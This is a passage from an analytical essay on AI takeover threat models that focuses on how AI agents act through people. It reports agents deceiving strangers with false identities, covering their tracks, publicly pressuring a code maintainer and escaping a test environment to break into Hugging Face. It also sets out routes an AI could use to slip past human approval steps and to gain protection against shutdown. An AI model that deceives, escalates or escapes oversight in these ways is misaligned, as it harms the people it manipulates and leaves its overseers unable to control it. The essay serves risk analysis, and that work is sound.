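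Shambaugh did not give in, but when he wrote about the episode, he estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen took the agent's side. Those commenters had no stake in the dispute, and the agent had never contacted them. If his estimate is roughly right, an AI that fails to persuade one person may still be able to turn some of the public against that person. A less patient volunteer might approve the next request just to avoid the trouble.

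The agent's operator later claimed anonymously to have given it little supervision. Outsiders can't check this, so it is unclear how far the attack was the agent's own idea. The post also became famous largely because people were fascinated by an AI insulting a programmer, so later posts like it would probably attract much less attention.

### The cases and the four conditions

The table leaves out the Astra exercises, since no real person had the chance to act or to stop anything.

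| Case | People act | Spreads onward | Serves the goal | Nobody stops it in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code offered to a GitHub project | No: the maintainer refused | Not among people, though later agents reused accounts | No | Failed: the maintainer, a member of the public and then AISI intervened |
| Package on PyPI | Unclear: 15 systems installed it, perhaps automatically | No sign of it | Doubtful: the database it reached was outside the exercise | Held: Anthropic found out afterwards |
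| Blog post about the matplotlib maintainer | Partly: some readers took the agent's side | Yes, helped by its novelty | No: the code stayed out | Failed for the code, but nobody prevented the post |

The third condition should be applied carefully here, because the agents' goals were small and mostly came from people. Mythos 5 was trying to find a piece of data its testers had hidden. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence in its own four incidents. The agent in AISI's exercise did try to cover its tracks, and Infobae quotes Anthropic as calling the agent's use of false identities a severe form of dishonesty that the company hadn't seen in any internal test. Even so, Anthropic concluded that the agent was focused on the exercise throughout. None of the agents was trying to gain power or avoid being switched off.

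An AI therefore doesn't need hostile aims to deceive strangers. One model did so in about a fifth of its runs, given only a difficult task, an open connection and no close supervision. This supports the part of the theoretical argument that assumes an AI would use people if they stood between it and its goal. It is much weaker evidence that an AI would run a patient, hidden campaign. These agents worked for hours or days, left public traces and, in the GitHub case, argued with someone who could read the code. An AI trying to keep a plan hidden would have good reason to behave differently, which would make it harder to notice.

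## Acting through people compared with acting directly

An AI that could do everything itself would have little reason to involve people, who are slow, forget things and can report it to the police. Working through people makes sense only if they can do something the AI can't, or can do a task with fewer resources or less risk. The table gives a rough judgement of four routes, based on how people and current AI systems have fared with each. A superintelligence might do better with any of them.

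| Route | Speed | Cost | Physical reach | Control over the result | Risk of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading a message | Days to years | Very low | Wide, but the AI can't choose who acts or where | Weak | High for the message, lower for its author |
| Spreading malware through people | Hours to years | Low to copy, often high to write | Only machines that run software | Strong over what the program does, weak over where it goes | Grows with every infected machine |
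| Paying or deceiving chosen people | Hours for an errand, years for a position of trust | Tens of dollars for an errand, more for anything risky | Anything a person can do | Moderate | Depends on how many people the AI approaches and what it asks |
| Direct action | Hours to weeks | Mostly computing time | Networked machines and robots | Strong | Fairly high where someone monitors the systems |

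Acting through people is slowest when they have to trust the AI first, as the XZ Utils maintainer had to trust Jia Tan, and fastest when they only have to open an attachment. An AI acting directly doesn't have to wait for anyone's trust, although it may take a while to find a way into a system.

Money would seldom determine whether an AI acts through people or directly, since sending messages costs it almost nothing and hiring people for errands is cheap. A failed attempt can do much more damage if it alerts someone who can stop the whole plan.

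Direct action gives the AI the most control, because it doesn't rely on people who may misunderstand it or have other motives. Its physical reach is limited, though. Software can damage equipment that other software controls, but it can't collect a parcel or sign a lease.

### When breaking in is enough

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and obtained data by breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that about 700 of the 1,200 agents that had been exchanging messages took part. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents were responsible.

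Forlini describes no attempt to persuade anyone. If an AI can break in without human help, persuasion matters mainly when a person controls the final step or the plan requires physical work. Stuxnet, for example, needed somebody to carry it into Natanz, and a bank may refuse to make a large payment until a manager approves it. The agent in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise turned to a human maintainer only after its first methods failed, which fits the idea that people are a second choice, though it is a single case.

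The break-in doesn't show that direct action would work everywhere. These agents had an unusually large computing budget, and a company that shares datasets with the public is probably easier to get into than a military network. Hugging Face also disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after its peak, although nobody had yet worked out who was behind it. A few days might be enough for an AI to copy a file, but not to build something that takes months.

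OpenAI says it has since improved its monitoring. If companies become much better at detecting break-ins, an AI will have more reason to act through people instead, even if people are no easier to fool than before.

### AI agents that hire people

In 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could get a stranger's help. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, asking for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers steered GPT-4 and operated the website on its behalf, though people often tell the story as if it had acted alone. The test showed that the model could produce a convincing lie, but gave little evidence about whether it could have organised the errand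 itself.

AI agents can now place such requests themselves through RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026 and lets them advertise tasks and pay people to do them. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes it as probably a gimmick, but some of the jobs are real. Semafor reported that an agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

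*Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes two more cases. Somebody in Budapest earned $70 by standing in a square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them, although the client was an artist trying out the website. In Porto, somebody earned €9 by walking slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The advertisement gave no reason, and the worker evidently didn't need one. It is unclear whether a person or an AI wanted this done. The worker might have responded differently to a request that looked harmful.

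It is hard to tell how many of the clients are AIs. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, found that 99 of 303 listings from 20 February (about a third) had arrived through channels meant for software. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, found that only 72 of 779 listings from 31 May (9%) had a label naming an agent or bot as the client. Those 72 came from 20 displayed names.

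Neither figure measures how often an AI decides for itself to hire someone. A person can use a channel meant for software, so the first figure may be too high. The labels may miss agents, because in February the site labelled nearly every client as human, including all 99 that had used the software channels. RentAHuman's founder told Pérez Colomé that people who run or use agents post most of the listings, so the share that AIs post on their own initiative is probably small.

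RentAHuman's own numbers make it look busier than it is. It advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but a profile doesn't show that anyone is working. Semafor reported more than 11,000 job advertisements, but that figure probably counts places for workers, because one listing can ask for hundreds of people. Mehta and Deshkumar found that the 303 listings they studied offered 12,049 places, of which clients had filled only 295, about 2.4%. (One sentence in their paper treats the 295 as listings, but that can't be right, since only 85 listings were assigned, completed or partly filled.) YeckehZaare found two rival websites nearly empty.

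RentAHuman has many willing workers but few serious clients. The 303 listings had attracted 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 per listing. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes earning nothing in two days, and one of the February researchers completed a small task as a test and was never paid. People who sign up for a site called RentAHuman are unusually open to working for an AI, but an AI looking for help could go where such people are.

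The median payment was $25 per worker, so an AI with a hidden purpose could pay for 40 errands with about $1,000. Workers see a description of their own task but not what it is for. YeckehZaare found that 37% of listings required photographs as evidence that the work was finished, and 27% required video. An AI could use this evidence to check results it couldn't see for itself, though the evidence can be faked and may reveal more about the client than the client intended.

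Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple rules for detecting abusive listings, which flagged 52 of the 303 with one false alarm. The website could easily add such rules, but they work on requests that look suspicious on their own. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that filters need to consider combinations of harmless-looking steps. That is much harder, especially if no single website has a record of all the steps.

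### An AI as an employer

Luna, an AI agent built by the San Francisco company Andon Labs, has recruited people for longer-term work. Andon Labs gave it $100,000 and told it to open a profitable shop. Luna posted job advertisements online within five minutes, then interviewed applicants by phone and chose two full-time workers, according to The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?*. Some applicants didn't realise they were talking to an AI.

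Luna still depended on people at Andon Labs, who signed the lease and helped with permits. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs also formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. An AI working in secret would need someone to do these things in their own name, which is one reason Karnofsky's scenario includes human allies.

Luna also had trouble controlling its staff. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and gave the worker only warnings and extra training. Months later, Andon Labs asked it to look up the policy. Luna then recommended dismissing the worker, and people at the company did so.

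A superintelligence presumably wouldn't forget its own rules, but it would still have to deal with a worker who overslept, even if the worker was honest and the AI paid on time. It might not be able to replace that worker quickly if no one else had access to a particular room.

### Money or memes

Paying people seems to work better than spreading a clever meme for nearly every specific task, because an employer can give exact instructions, ask for proof and correct mistakes. Payment can also get people to do dull work, which persuasion barely did in the petition experiments. Thousands of people applied to do tedious tasks on RentAHuman for a few dollars.

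Payment works less well when the AI needs many people to want something. It couldn't easily pay a whole electorate to oppose shutting it down, and if it tried, the payments would leave records and somebody would ask where the money came from. A popular message might help because its supporters would sincerely believe it and nobody could expose them as hired. A mass message is therefore more useful for winning political protection than for getting a task done, but the evidence of lasting effects is also weakest for political protection.

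### How long an AI would need people

Some people think an AI would rely on human help only until there were enough robots. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that software limits today's robots more than hardware does, so a sufficiently capable AI could make much better use of the machines that already exist. They add that the longer AIs take to become very intelligent, the more robots they will have to use.

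This is a reasonable argument about the direction of change, but better software wouldn't remove every need for people. Robots need spare parts, electricity and repairs, and people currently run most of the mines, factories and power stations that provide these. An AI that controlled a million robots but couldn't replace a broken motor would still need the cooperation of someone who could. The period in which an AI has to act through people might therefore be long.

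Even a short period of acting through people could matter a great deal. If the AI needed one person for one afternoon to gain control of a robot factory, indirect action would have been decisive. The argument that an AI would need people only until it could act directly is about how long it would depend on them, and leaves open whether it could use them to reach that point.

### Weak points and alarms

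Security specialists often say that people are the weakest point in any secure system, because a strong password is no help if its owner gives it away. Others argue that people are the most likely to sound the alarm, as Andres Freund did about the backdoor in XZ Utils. Both can be true of the same organisation, because one person's mistake can be enough to let an attacker in, but the attack can still be stopped if one person notices it and gets someone to listen.

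An organisation's decision process can greatly change an AI's chance of getting a request approved. Suppose any one of 50 employees can approve it, and each has a 2% chance of believing a false story. If the AI could try them all without anyone reporting it, it would have a 64% chance of getting approval. If two particular people must both approve, and they judge independently, the chance falls to 0.04%. The second person often trusts the first and barely checks, so the real improvement would be smaller. Requiring two approvals also doesn't protect against an AI that breaks in and bypasses the approval system.

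I think people are more likely to raise the alarm about a strange request than an ordinary one. The maintainer in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise could read the code, but a courier asked to deliver a sealed box can't inspect the contents. An AI would therefore run the greatest risk of being caught when it needed someone with special knowledge or access to do something unusual, and the least when it needed a routine errand. A plan that would give an AI real power probably requires at least one of the riskier requests.

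### An AI with no new technology

Many AI takeover scenarios depend on inventions that nobody knows how to make. Suppose instead that a superintelligence is loose on the internet and can copy itself, but can't make itself smarter or invent new technology. It would have to earn money, hire people and build influence, as an ambitious company would, until machines could do everything it needed from its workers.

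A superintelligent AI would have large advantages over a human tycoon. It could manage thousands of projects at once and would never retire, and its copies might co-operate better than a board of directors does. But rival AIs with the same abilities could block it, so its success would depend heavily on whether any existed. People could also try to shut it down once they saw what was happening.

Someone who expects the AI to win might say that it needn't hide, because by the time governments were debating a shutdown, many companies would be earning money from it and many workers would depend on it for their wages. They would have a financial reason to oppose the shutdown, whether or not they liked the AI. This resembles the memetic cocoon, except that people would protect the AI for income rather than out of devotion, which makes it seem more plausible to me. It still requires governments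 to hesitate for long enough, and they might not if the AI had already hurt people.

Sceptics can point out that many clever people want power and very few get much of it. Some of their limits, such as having one body and a short life, wouldn't apply to an AI. But ambitious people are also limited by those they rely on, such as allies who change sides or employees who take the money and do the work badly. An AI that acted through people would have the same problems. It might manage them better than any human boss, but we can't learn how much better from the thought experiment, because its premise is that the AI is more capable.

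This version hardly involves memes or malware. The AI has to act through people for years, but most of what it needs from them is the kind of work people already do for a salary.

### How institutions rank the danger

Official assessments mostly concern AI that changes what people believe, rather than AI that hires them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, says concern has moved from misleading content sent to large audiences towards subtler manipulation, such as flattery and exploiting emotions. It links the change to how many people now talk to AI systems. ChatGPT alone grew from 200 million to 700 million weekly users in a year.

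According to a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy, the report finds measurable changes of belief in experiments but little evidence that AI-generated content is manipulating people at scale. It also says that researchers don't know whether AI is as good at creating false beliefs as true ones, and that ethical concerns make realistic tests difficult. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because successful manipulation is hard to recognise from outside.

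In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety rules. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The company wanted to turn its earlier research on AI manipulation into something it could test for. It expected such harm to develop fairly slowly, giving society's existing defences time to work. Defining the threshold by results rather than tactics seems wise, since manipulative tactics usually added little in the company's own experiments.

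In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. The revised framework focuses on dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm is immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI left persuasion to its investigations of misuse and its other rules, including limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying. It continued to track cybersecurity, which covers much of what an AI could do by acting directly.

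OpenAI's criteria suit mass persuasion fairly well, but suit the persuasion of a single person much less well. In the experiments with debaters, most of the AI's effect on opinions had disappeared within ten months, so it was neither an immediate harm nor a permanent change. But if an AI persuades one engineer to give it access to a system it couldn't break into, the harm may be immediate and irreversible, even if the engineer later regrets it.
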